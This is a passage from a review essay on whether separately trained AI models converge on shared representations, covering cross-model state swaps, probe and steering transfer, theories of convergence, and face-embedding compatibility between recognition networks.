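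The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41 per cent of swaps (34 to 46 per cent across pairs). With random or shuffled rotations, it did so in at most 2.2 per cent. When the researchers inserted the recipient's own "France" state, the median was still only 55 per cent, presumably because other parts of the prompt had already picked up information about Germany. The rotated states therefore worked about three quarters as often as the recipient's own, which set the limit for this kind of swap.

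Pairs of models from the same family did little better than pairs from different families. The median was 43 per cent for the nine same-family pairs and 40 per cent for the other eleven, so a common developer or design can't be the main explanation. However, ten of those eleven pairs include Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence across families mostly shows how other models relate to that one.

More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted linear map but penalises large weights, did better than the rotation in one pair and worse in eleven. After the researchers corrected the size of its output, it did better in four pairs and worse in three. A trained neural network also did better than the rotation in one pair and worse in eleven.

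*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* suggests a partial reason why a rotation works so well. In a plain network, the weights can be adjusted to compensate for any invertible change of coordinates, as the first section explained. But current language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer uses it. The weights can still compensate for a rotation, because it preserves lengths, but not for an uneven stretch. A model's computation therefore determines the angles between its vectors. This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles.

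### Chains, compression and facts a model fails to recall

Rotating a state from model A to model B and then to model C gave a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of rotating it directly from A to C. We would expect a larger loss of accuracy at each step if every pair of models matched differently. Cheng and colleagues also reduced each model's states, which have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, to the 256 directions in which they vary most. The rotation still kept a median of 74 per cent of its accuracy. They conclude that the models share a structure with far fewer dimensions than the models themselves.

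Cheng and colleagues also tested facts that a model stores but fails to recall, which they call dark memories. A rotated state from another model recovered 18 per cent of these. Control methods recovered 1.1 per cent or less, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that recall can fail because the model builds a poor key, even though the fact is in its weights. That conclusion holds only if the other model's state does not already contain the answer.

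Any of three differences could explain why this swap worked when Zhang and Xin's was so destructive. Cheng and colleagues used larger models, and they replaced one state, while Zhang and Xin replaced the states for a whole prompt. The Stanford map was also only applied to vectors for the subject of a fact. Nobody has yet varied these differences one at a time.

The success is also narrow. Recalling a single fact is much simpler than following an argument or assessing a job applicant, and models with 27 billion parameters are small by current standards. Because the test includes only facts that both models recall, it can't measure how much information one model has that the other lacks. For people, the closest parallel is a famous name, which both models would probably have information about. A recipient whose weights hold nothing about a private person would have nothing to recall, however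 well the other model's internal state transferred.

### Carrying probes and steering directions across

Researchers can also transfer probes and steering directions from one model to another. A linear probe reads an attribute from a model's hidden states, and a steering direction is a vector that researchers add to those states to change the model's behaviour. If a probe or direction from one model works in another, both models must encode the attribute in corresponding ways.

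Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 110 pairs of post-trained models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted each map by ridge regression on unlabelled text. One tool was a probe that tells positive film reviews from negative ones. Another picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and they tested it on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on ARC, a set of science questions. The results depended heavily on the text behind the map:

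| Text used to fit the map | Accuracy on reviews | Share of TruthfulQA gain kept | Share of ARC gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 57.5% | 15% | −66% |
| Ordinary questions | 81.7% | 77% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions plus text like the tool's own | 89.6% | 98% | 88% |

The recipients' own review probes averaged 89.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The "gain" is how much a recipient's own tool raises the recipient's accuracy above its unaided level, so a negative share means the transferred tool lowered accuracy.

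This happens because a map can learn only about directions in which the text used to fit it varies. In the simplest case, if the text has total squared spread v along the tool's direction and the ridge penalty is λ, the map keeps v/(v + λ) of the tool. That is 99 per cent when v is 99 times λ, and nothing when the text never varies in that direction. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, while the tool is applied to a question together with an answer.

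This matters for *Plato's Key* too, because Cheng and colleagues fitted and tested their rotation on the same kinds of facts. The rotation might do much worse on other kinds of text.

Probes, which read a model's internal states, may transfer between models more easily than directions that steer its behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* moved both between three models using maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, and the steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect. Part of that gap may come from the text used to fit the maps. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction that makes models decline requests kept 54 per cent of its effect under a map fitted on ordinary questions. Adding 32 relevant prompts raised this to 102 per cent, so the transferred direction worked as well as the recipient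 model's own.

Steering can also transfer from text to images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes taking the difference between a text-only language model's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotating it, and adding it to the representation of one half of a picture in a model that handles both images and text. In 92 per cent of such tests, the second model's output placed the new object in that half only. Transfer was much weaker between the language model and image classifiers trained without text. In either direction, the transferred vector had 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the recipient's own vector.

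### Trask's case that the hypothesis is now validated

Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask drew much larger conclusions from it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026). He argues that networks are converging on the same neurons and that laboratories are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI. They could save most of that money by transplanting old neurons into new models. Capabilities would rise quickly and then level off as the supply of new concepts ran out, which would limit the danger from AI that improves itself. Trask also thinks the finding weakens the argument that training is creative enough to count as fair use of copyrighted work, and that it should make dangerous capabilities easier to find and isolate. He qualifies most of these consequences with "if true", although his title says the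 hypothesis has already been validated.

Trask repeatedly puts the overlap between models at 99.99 per cent. *Plato's Key* does not measure this overlap, and could not, because it keeps only facts that both models recall. Cheng and colleagues also did not find the same neurons in both models. A rotation generally mixes all of the donor's neurons into each of the recipient's, whereas reordering the neurons would be enough if they matched one to one.

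The result doesn't support the claimed savings either, because the recipient supplied "Paris" from its own weights. No knowledge or skill moved into a model that lacked it. Agreement between models isn't evidence of a plateau, because models that learned from similar data will agree on a great deal however much is left to discover. The copyright argument assumes that models end up alike whatever data they learn from, but *Plato's Key* compared finished models and did not vary their training data, so it didn't test this.

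Trask's case is stronger for interpretability, where Armstrong and colleagues provide better evidence than *Plato's Key* does. If a tool built for one model works in another after a little fitting, researchers don't have to rebuild it from scratch for every new model. But Armstrong and colleagues transferred only single directions and a simple probe, and did not test the larger circuits that a complex capability may depend on. Finding one direction that changes a behaviour also does not rule out other ways for the network to produce a dangerous capability.

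## What makes separately trained models alike?

Separately trained models share training data, objectives and architectures, and each of these could make their representations similar. The similarity could also come from the world that the data describe, in which case models might end up alike whatever data they learn from, as Trask assumes.

It matters whether models are alike because they share training data or because they represent the same world. Suppose two models place a politician near the same colleagues only because both learned from the same encyclopedia. A developer who used other sources might get a different arrangement, and an error in the encyclopedia would affect both models. If the arrangement instead reflects how the politicians are actually related, it would survive a change of sources, and a developer could probably avoid it only by making the model less accurate.

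Each cause predicts something different:

| Main cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| The structure of the world | Models agree even if they learned about the same things from unrelated data |
| Overlapping training data | Similarity rises with the number of shared examples |
| The training objective | Models with different objectives differ even if they learned from the same data |
| The architecture | Models of one design resemble each other more than they resemble models of another design |

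Several causes can act at once and are hard to separate in large models. According to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), today's models are too large to train on completely independent data, and no one has yet settled how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from small, artificial experiments.

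### Models that share a world but no data

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, invented pairs of languages with no words in common. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol, which expands into two, then four, and so on down to the words, forming a tree. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels of the tree but have different rules for the lower ones. To produce a sentence and its translation, the researchers generated one upper tree and completed it using each language's lower-level rules.

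Researchers trained two models to predict the next word, each on a different artificial language. The models represented a sentence and its translation similarly in their middle layers, but much less so near the input and output. The more levels of structure the languages shared, the more similar the models were. An ideal predictor would show this pattern, because it works up from the words to the abstract symbols and then back down to the next word, so the shared symbols dominate in the middle. The languages had no text in common, so overlapping text can't explain the result. However, the models had the same architecture and objective, and the researchers built the common structure into the languages.

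Models trained on data about the same world can still represent it differently. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small language models on questions and answers about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw each city only as a code number and never saw a map. Models that learned only distances arranged the cities in threads, while models that learned only angles arranged them on a surface. Both kinds answered their own questions accurately, so they didn't need the same arrangement to be accurate.

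Models that learned two or three kinds of question were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 between those that shared no kind of question. Huh and colleagues had predicted something like this, arguing that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. All of Park's models had the same architecture, so the result can't show that different architectures would converge too.

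### A theorem about pairs

The idealised case that Huh and colleagues work out concerns a model that learns which events occur together. The similarity it gives to two events a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If rain appears in 20 per cent of scenes, umbrellas in 10 per cent and both in 8 per cent, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.08/(0.2 × 0.1)), or log 4. It is the same whether we count photographs or captions, provided both record every event.

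Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains real models. Events may occur together at different rates in different datasets. Vectors with a few thousand entries may be too small to reproduce the values for billions of items, and it is unclear why a language model would learn these values.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a result for a different kind of model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that belong together. One part of its training objective favors similar vectors for the two inputs, and a second term stops the model from giving every input the same vector.

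Suppose an image model learns from pairs of photographs of one scene, and a text model learns from pairs of descriptions of one scene. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, the two models learn the same representation up to a rotation, although neither ever sees the other's data. The proof has three steps:

1. If every photograph and every description identifies its scene, we can treat both models as functions that assign a vector to each scene.
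2. If both sets of pairs connect the same scenes equally often, both models are solving the same problem.
3. If that problem has only one best solution up to rotation, both models must find it.

In a simple example, four scenes are equally common: a first dance and a cake-cutting at a wedding, and a corner kick and a penalty at a football match. In 60 per cent of training pairs, both inputs show the same scene. In 30 per cent they show two different scenes from the same event, and in 10 per cent they show scenes from different events. Each model gives every scene one number, and its four numbers must have average 0 and variance 1.

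The best solution is +1 for both wedding scenes and −1 for both football scenes, or the reverse. Only 10 per cent of pairs then differ, each by 2, so the average squared difference is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Grouping the dance with the corner kick and the cake with the penalty would give 1.4. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the inputs are pictures or words, so both models reach the same answer, except that one may have its signs flipped.

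If each model had two numbers per scene, the second could equally well separate the dance from the cake or the corner kick from the penalty, so the image model might do one and the text model the other. The theorem therefore assumes no such tie. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this condition is enough for one standard form of the objective. They also prove that models whose pairs connect somewhat different scenes can differ only by a limited amount. The limit is tighter when the models' pairs are more alike and when the directions the models keep are well separated from those they discard.

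The theorem also assumes a finite world, unlimited data and perfect training. The first step of its proof requires captions to fully identify their scenes, which real captions don't do. For other objectives, Simon and colleagues cite comparable proofs that several kinds of training lead to the same representation at their best possible solution, if the process that generates the data is suitable.

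### Why next-word prediction does poorly

Encoding a writer's style doesn't help a model learn to match two people's descriptions of the same scene, because the two choose different words. It can help a model learn to match two passages from one document, which share an author and a vocabulary as well as a subject, but no image model could reproduce that style.

Next-word prediction pairs a passage with its own continuation. Its training loss has the same two parts as a JEPA's:

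−⟨h, w_y⟩ + log Σ_v exp⟨h, w_v⟩

Here h is the vector for the text so far, w_y is the vector for the word that comes next, and the sum covers every word v in the vocabulary. The first part pulls h towards the right word, and the second penalises similarity to all the words. But the pairs come from within one document, so Balestriero and LeCun expected language models to match image models less well. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover next-word prediction, so they tested that expectation.

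They trained text models on the captions and descriptions of 940 million web images and compared them with DINOv2 on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items that Huh and colleagues used:

| Text model | Parameters | Neighbour score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-word predictor trained on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
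| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The JEPA scored higher than every language model in the comparison, and it still did when the researchers replaced DINOv2 with one of CLIP's image encoders. A JEPA of the same size scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while the next-word predictor needed 900 million, about 42 times as many, to reach 0.111.

The JEPA's training required information about which texts described the same image, but its objective also contributed to the gain. In a smaller test with human captions, Balestriero and LeCun gave a next-word predictor two captions of the same image in a row. Its score with an image model rose only from 0.042 to 0.043, compared with 0.062 for the JEPA.

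The JEPA's higher score than the 72-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret. An AI captioner that could see the images wrote two of the three texts for each one, so the JEPA learned indirectly from a model trained on images and text together. When the researchers used only the original web caption and a paraphrase written without access to the image, a smaller JEPA's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison between objectives avoids this problem because it used identical texts.

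The experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions, because DINOv2 learns from crops of a single photograph, which share a viewpoint and lighting. In a test with video, DINOv2 resembled an image model trained on crops of a single frame more than one trained on different frames of the same clip. Models were more alike when their training pairs were alike, even when those pairs were not the best kind for isolating the scene. This fits the theorem, but it also means part of the likeness between models reflects how they learned.

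### Data or task?

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied data and task directly. In one set of experiments, they trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared from none to all of their examples. The models' representations were generally more similar when the datasets overlapped more, including on types of data that neither model had trained on.

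In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but learned different labels, so one might name the shape while the other named the digit. Their representations were more similar when their labels had more attributes in common, which shows that the task mattered even when the data were the same.

The researchers then calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing the degree of overlap helps predict the similarity score. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both varied together. I would not rank the causes by these figures, because they come from different datasets and mixes of models, and a strong relationship can still involve a small change in similarity. Even the datasets with no shared examples came from the same source, so the experiment does not show what happens when models learn from unrelated data.

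In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 existing vision models on 23 sets of images. They tested whether two models that are relatively alike on one set, such as flowers, are also relatively alike on another, such as medical scans. The average correlation between sets was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between models trained to classify images and models trained on images and text. Architecture and size affected the correlation less than the training objective did.

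This study measures how stable similarity is, not how much of it there is. The effects of training objective and data are also hard to separate, because only models trained on images and text had used the largest datasets. A bigger problem for the Platonic account is that many pairs of models classified a broad set of everyday images well despite having quite different representations. High performance and similarity were much more closely related on narrow sets, such as flowers.

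Architecture has the least support of the four causes in these comparisons. However, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks can score as more alike than trained ones, a result examined in a later section.

### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a representation recur across models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They showed 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of objects and broke each model's table of similarities between the photographs into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals, and another for red things. They then scored each dimension on how consistently it reappeared in the other models, from about 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match in every other model).

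The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Human raters found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, while 80 per cent of the most universal ones grouped objects by kind, sometimes together with their appearance. The idiosyncratic dimensions contributed as much as the universal ones to a model's overall similarities, so models that agree strongly on kinds of object can still differ a great deal in other ways.

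A model's average score had almost no correlation with its size or its accuracy. Mahner and colleagues also found no significant effect of architecture among 64 models trained on the same images, or of dataset size among 12 matched models. They conclude that no single design choice accounts for the universal dimensions, and suggest that the dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. In support of this, models with more universal dimensions better predicted both activity in a macaque's visual cortex and people's judgements of which objects are alike.

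The objective did matter in one of the study's comparisons, so these results conflict less than they first seem to with the theorem, in which the choice of training pairs is decisive. Among models with the same architecture and data, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Extreme data also mattered. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar models trained on varied objects. Some of the other comparisons were too small to rule out a real effect.

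The theorem also suggests why broad categories might recur under many objectives. Differences in training pairs have little effect on directions that are well separated from the rest. In Balestriero and LeCun's test with human captions, the correlation between the image and text models was 0.70 along the text model's leading direction and about 0.1 by the sixtieth, although noise could produce the same pattern. The difference between animals and vehicles is probably large enough to appear in a leading direction whatever the objective, while finer differences depend more on training. Differences between individual people are fine differences, so data and objective should matter more for them than for kinds of object.

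Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a rival to the Platonic account. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism can sense and use, which for a bee includes ultraviolet but not red. They argue that models and brains become alike where their data, goals and designs overlap, and that no single best representation exists. The remaining differences between models should then follow from their training, whereas they should be mostly error if all models are approaching one ideal. Results from the city models favour the Umwelt account, since each task produced its own arrangement fairly consistently across random starts. But each of those models learned only one task, and the Platonic claim is that models converge as they learn many.

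### Shared attributes and rare words

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a list of which attributes each object has. In their account, a model's vector for an object is a weighted sum of directions for the object's attributes, plus noise, and the directions and weights differ between models.

Suppose a lemon is yellow, sour and a fruit, a lime is green, sour and a fruit, and a canary is yellow, a bird and a singer. If a model's attribute directions are at right angles and it weights all attributes equally, the lemon's similarity to the lime is 2/3 and to the canary 1/3. A model that gives colour somewhat more weight might have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4. The lime is still the lemon's nearest neighbour, but the distances have changed. This would explain why vision and language models agree more on neighbours than on distances. With enough weight on colour, the canary would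 become the nearest neighbour.

The researchers tested the idea by using sparse autoencoders to extract attribute-like features from 30 sets of representations. These features usually shared more neighbours across models than the original vectors did, especially between images and text. The result supports their account of what models share but doesn't establish why models learn the same attributes. The attributes might come from the world, or from the way people photograph and describe it.

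Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error in statistical estimates shrinks at the same rate as data increases, which suggests that the noise comes from limited data. The pattern persisted when the researchers compared only words of one grammatical type. If names behave like other words, models should agree more about famous people than about obscure ones.

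### Alike, but about what?

Even a perfect match between two models would not show what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't tell us whether the state represents "dog", which would make the second case a mistake, or "dog or horse in poor light". Similarity scores compare patterns of correlation, so they can't settle which of these a model represents, and two models that match could both represent the wrong thing.

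For example, two face-recognition models might both give similar vectors to every photograph of one man because he always wears the same glasses. Their representations would match, but both would be encoding the glasses rather than the man.

Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends on what it does in the system, including how later parts of the system use it. The swaps in *Plato's Key* provide some evidence of this kind, because the recipient used the donor's state to look up the capital of France. Similarity scores alone don't. The objection is compatible with the more modest claim that models converge on the same statistical structure, but it implies that agreement between two models about a person doesn't show that they know who she is.

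## Do different vision models encode the same face alike?

Two face-recognition networks can produce embeddings of the same face that look completely unrelated. A simple map fitted on other people's faces usually aligns the two embeddings. The most striking results come from tests that match embeddings of the same photograph, which is easier than matching different photographs of the same person.

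### How a network learns to tell people apart

During training, a face network usually ends in a classifier with one output for each person in the training photographs. Each output has its own direction in the embedding space. Training moves each photograph's embedding towards the direction of the person shown and away from the other people's directions.

ArcFace, a widely used method, makes this harder by adding a margin. Suppose a photograph is 40 degrees from its own person's direction and 45 degrees from someone else's. An ordinary classifier would identify it correctly. With a margin of 30 degrees, training treats the photograph as if it were 70 degrees from its own person, so it counts as a mistake until it is at least 30 degrees closer to the right person than to anyone else. This packs each person's photographs together and spreads different people apart.

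The finished system has to recognise people who were not in the training data, so engineers discard the classifier, as McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, explain. To compare two photographs, the system scales both embeddings to length 1 and computes

d = 1 − f(x₁) · f(x₂)

where f(x₁) · f(x₂) is the cosine of the angle between them. If d is below a threshold, the system declares a match. Engineers set the threshold by how often they are willing to accept a stranger. For one network that Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, trained, a match needs a cosine of at least 0.38, which only about one pair of strangers in 10,000 reaches.

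### Two results that seem to conflict

McNeely-White and colleagues tested four networks that each describe a face with 512 numbers. Two had the same design but learned from different datasets, and the other two had different designs but learned from the same dataset. They used 6,000 pairs of news photographs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) collection. Half the pairs show the same person twice, and the rest show two different people.

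Each network judged 98.7 to 99.5 per cent of the pairs correctly on its own. When the two photographs in a pair went through different networks, accuracy was close to chance. The researchers then fitted a linear map from one network to the other on 2,700 matching pairs, and accuracy on pairs they had left out rose to between 98.1 and 99.0 per cent. Each matching pair was two different photographs of the same person, so the map had to carry over information about the person and not just the picture.

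The group found similar maps between ten networks that classify objects, but high accuracy is weaker evidence there. If C_A and C_B are the tables of weights in two classifiers, and C_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C_B, we can usually build the map

M = C_B⁺ C_A

Applying M to network A's embedding and then using B's classifier gives exactly A's answer, because C_B C_B⁺ cancels out. The calculation never uses B's own embeddings, so the result would be the same if they were random numbers. McNeely-White and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their maps without the classifiers. The problem doesn't arise with faces, because the test compares embeddings directly.

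In 2021 the same group also tried rotations. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of strangers, the networks recognised 96 per cent of true matches on their own, 95 per cent after a linear map and 91 per cent after a rotation. Most of what one network encodes about a face therefore survives a rotation, which can't stretch anything.

*Revealing and analyzing the shared structure of deep face embeddings* (McNeely-White) extends the comparison from individuals to demographic groups. The method represents each group by the main directions in which its members' embeddings vary and measures the angles between one group's directions and another's. Rotating the whole space leaves those angles unchanged, so they can be compared across models without fitting a map between the models. Across ten models, the distances computed from these angles reflected demographic differences.

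Bhatta and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained ten copies of each of three network designs, using the same images and settings. For the two designs based on ResNet, a standard convolutional network, the copies were almost equally accurate and could even use the same match threshold. But two photographs of one person processed by different copies typically got a lower similarity score than photographs of two strangers processed by a single copy. In all 45 pairs of copies, even the highest score for a true match fell below the threshold. The researchers call the templates "strongly incompatible".

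But they compared the stored templates directly, without first fitting a map between them. Suppose one network's templates were an exact copy of another's, except for a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a randomly rotated copy averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A threshold of 0.38 would be more than eight standard deviations away, so virtually no true match would reach it, and the test couldn't distinguish the rotated copy from an unrelated network.

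We would also expect rotated copies to share a threshold, since a rotation preserves every score within a copy. The shared threshold doesn't prove that the copies are rotations of one another, but McCann's copies of a small language model turned out to be close to rotations. Both groups can therefore be right, because the embeddings are incompatible as stored but largely compatible after mapping one copy's embeddings onto another's. A new template from a retrained network would then protect someone only against a thief who can't fit that map, which we discuss in a later section.

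### Fourteen models and three kinds of map

In *Are Face Embeddings Compatible Across Deep Neural Network Models?*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) ran a much broader test on four face-recognition networks (ArcFace, AdaFace, MagFace and KPRPE) and ten general vision models. The general models included CLIP and ALIGN, which learned from captioned images; SAM, which learned to outline objects; and LLaVA and BLIP-2, which connect an image encoder to a language model.

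The photographs came from three collections: CFP, with ten frontal photographs of each of 500 celebrities; LFW, with 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people; and CASIA-WebFace, with five photographs of each of 10,575 people. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted the map on 70 per cent of the people, tested it on the other 30 per cent, and averaged the results over five random splits. The networks' original training data may still have included the people used for testing.

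They tried a rotation, an unrestricted linear map and ridge regression. Between two 512-dimensional spaces, a rotation has 130,816 adjustable parameters and an unrestricted map has 262,144. The unrestricted map overfitted with few training photographs but did best on average with enough of them.

In the identification test, the researchers converted a photograph's embedding from one model to another and searched the second model's embeddings for the closest. In the verification test, they took pairs of photographs and set a threshold that accepted 1 per cent of strangers. These are the results on CFP, with a rotation as the map:

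| Models | Right person ranked first, before | Right person ranked first, after | True matches accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | 0.57% | 98.53% | 68.41% |
| KPRPE to MagFace | 0.79% | 76.69% | 58.00% |
| BLIP-2 to LLaVA | 0.60% | 98.63% | 91.59% |
| CLIP to ALIGN | 0.20% | 94.59% | 57.29% |
| DINOv2 to ViT | 0.75% | 81.55% | 15.47% |
| InternVL3 to SAM | 0.59% | 19.35% | 5.79% |

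With 150 people in the test set, guessing would find the right person 0.67 per cent of the time. Before the rotation, the models performed at that level, and verification was also close to guessing, at about 1 per cent.

Verification is harder partly because one threshold has to work for everyone. Suppose Ana's best true match scores 0.5 and her closest stranger scores 0.4, while Ben's score 0.3 and 0.2. Both searches rank the right person first, but any threshold low enough to accept Ben's true match also accepts the stranger as Ana.

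The face networks did better on the other two collections, accepting an average of 97 per cent of true matches on LFW and 89 per cent on CASIA-WebFace, against 64 per cent on CFP, possibly because the CFP maps were trained on only 350 people. The general models averaged 32 per cent on both CFP and LFW, and 22 per cent on CASIA-WebFace. When the researchers accepted only one stranger in 1,000, most pairs of general models recognised fewer than 15 per cent of true matches.

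It is hard to know how much of this shortfall comes from the map, because Rubab and colleagues don't report how well each model does when it processes both photographs. The general models never learned to recognise individuals and might do badly even without a conversion. For the face networks ArcFace and AdaFace, the map hardly depends on which photographs the researchers use to fit it. A map from ArcFace to AdaFace fitted on LFW accepted 88.8 per cent of true matches on CASIA-WebFace, compared with 89.4 per cent for one fitted on CASIA-WebFace itself.

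### Matching a person or matching a photograph

The identification scores look much less impressive if the gallery, the set of embeddings to be searched, included the photograph used as the query. Rubab and colleagues define the gallery as all the images and don't say that they removed that photograph. If they left it in, a search succeeds when the converted embedding finds the same photograph in the other model, even if it would miss every other photograph of that person.

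Their results on LFW show that they must have left the query photograph in the gallery. For one experiment, they fitted maps on CFP and tested them on everyone in LFW, including 4,069 people who have only one photograph. Without the query photograph in the gallery, 31 per cent of searches would have had no right answer, and no pair of models could have scored above about 69 per cent. But the unrestricted map from InternVL3 to Kosmos-2 scored 98.8 per cent, and the rotation from LLaVA to CLIP scored 94.6 per cent.

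Matching two embeddings of the same photograph is much easier than matching different photographs of the same person, because lighting, hair, expression and background can all help. This probably explains part of the gap between general models' scores on the two tests. DINOv2 to ViT, for example, ranked the right person first in 82 per cent of searches on CFP, but recognised only 15 per cent of true matches in verification.

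The identification results still show that the models' encodings of a picture correspond, because a map fitted on some people also converts one model's encodings of new people's photographs into another's. But that correspondence may not involve the person's identity. The verification results are better evidence that the models encode identity alike, although the paper doesn't say whether any of the true matches paired a photograph with itself. The earlier test by McNeely-White and colleagues is cleaner because every true match used two different photographs. It supports a shared encoding of identity among face networks, but it didn't test the general models.

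Some of the highest scores are also hard to interpret because the models are related. LLaVA's image encoder is a larger version of the CLIP model in the test, so a good match between the two is weak evidence that unrelated models converge. ArcFace and AdaFace are a better case because they learned from different datasets, although both datasets contain web photographs and may include many of the same celebrities. Some of the networks in the 2020 test had no people in common in their training data.

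### Why the direction of the map matters

Converting from model A to model B can work much better than converting from B to A. Rubab and colleagues found that the two directions differed by an average of 15.7 percentage points in how often the right person ranked first, and by more than 49 points in the most extreme cases.

A converted embedding is rarely exactly right, and an error that would be harmless in a model that places different people's embeddings far apart can produce the wrong match in one that places them close together. SAM and Florence-2 were the hardest models to convert into, even though their embeddings converted reasonably well into other models. SAM's embeddings have only 256 entries, which may lose detail, but Florence-2's have 768, more than any of the face networks' embeddings. The researchers conclude that how well a model separates people also matters.

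Some pairs of models hold related information but arrange it differently. When MagFace's encodings of faces in CFP were mapped to KPRPE's, a rotation ranked the right person first in 65 per cent of searches, and an unrestricted map in 83 per cent. For InternVL3 to SAM on CASIA-WebFace, the figures were 6 and 49 per cent. Unlike a rotation, an unrestricted map can undo uneven stretching, so these models' states are closer to being interchangeable than to having the same geometry.

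When Rubab and colleagues grouped the general models by how well their representations converted into one another, SAM separated from the rest first, followed by Florence-2 and ALIGN. CLIP, BLIP-2, LLaVA and InternVL3 formed a close group, which the researchers attribute to a shared aim of relating images to text. This explanation fits the previous section's evidence that training objectives matter, but the models' common use of CLIP-like encoders could produce the same grouping.

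### Why a linear map might be enough

Faces vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, expression and lighting. Rubab and colleagues picture all possible faces as a curved surface with few dimensions, which each model bends into its own embedding space. The exact conversion between two models could be complicated. Close to the average face, though, both surfaces are nearly flat, just as a small patch of the Earth is, and a linear map is a good approximation:

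f₂(u) ≈ f₂(ū) + W (f₁(u) − f₁(ū))

Here u is a face, ū is the average face, f₁ and f₂ are the two models, and W is the fitted map. In practice, the average embedding of the training photographs replaces the embedding of the average face. If the two models also assign roughly the same inner product to every pair of faces, W is a rotation.

The researchers did not test this interpretation, and the flat-patch part seems a poor fit for face networks. In the network that Bhatta and colleagues describe, nearly all pairs of strangers have a cosine below 0.38, which puts them more than about 68 degrees apart, so the embeddings do not occupy a small patch. Yet linear maps work better between face networks than between general models, even though faces are only a small part of what general models represent.

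McNeely-White and colleagues point instead to a theorem by Roeder and colleagues, which doesn't need a small patch. Suppose two networks learn to give the same probabilities to the same list of people. In each network, the log of the ratio between two people's probabilities is the inner product of the embedding with a fixed vector:

log (pᵢ / pⱼ) = f(x) · (wᵢ − wⱼ)

If the probabilities agree for enough people, these equations imply that each embedding is a linear function of the other. The theorem doesn't strictly cover real face networks, because they learn from limited data and often from different lists of people.

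The training objective alone can't explain the result either. A network could satisfy it by giving each new person an arbitrary direction, far from everyone else's. A map fitted on 350 people would then be useless for the next 150, because the first group's directions wouldn't predict the second group's. The maps do work on new people, so the networks must also overlap to some extent in which strangers they encode as similar.

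## How do language models encode individual people, and do they agree?

Unlike a face network, a language model that reads "Barack Obama" must draw almost everything about him from its weights. Researchers have studied how individual models do this for famous people, and what models infer about strangers from a conversation. A brief search found no published comparison of how several language models arrange the same set of people, though one may exist. The evidence on whether they agree is therefore indirect.

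### A neuron for Barack Obama

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain contains "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for similar "entity cells" in language models. A neuron in these models detects a pattern in the hidden state and, when active, adds a fixed vector to that state. An entity cell would detect one named thing, such as a person, city or film, and add a vector that helps later layers recall facts about it.

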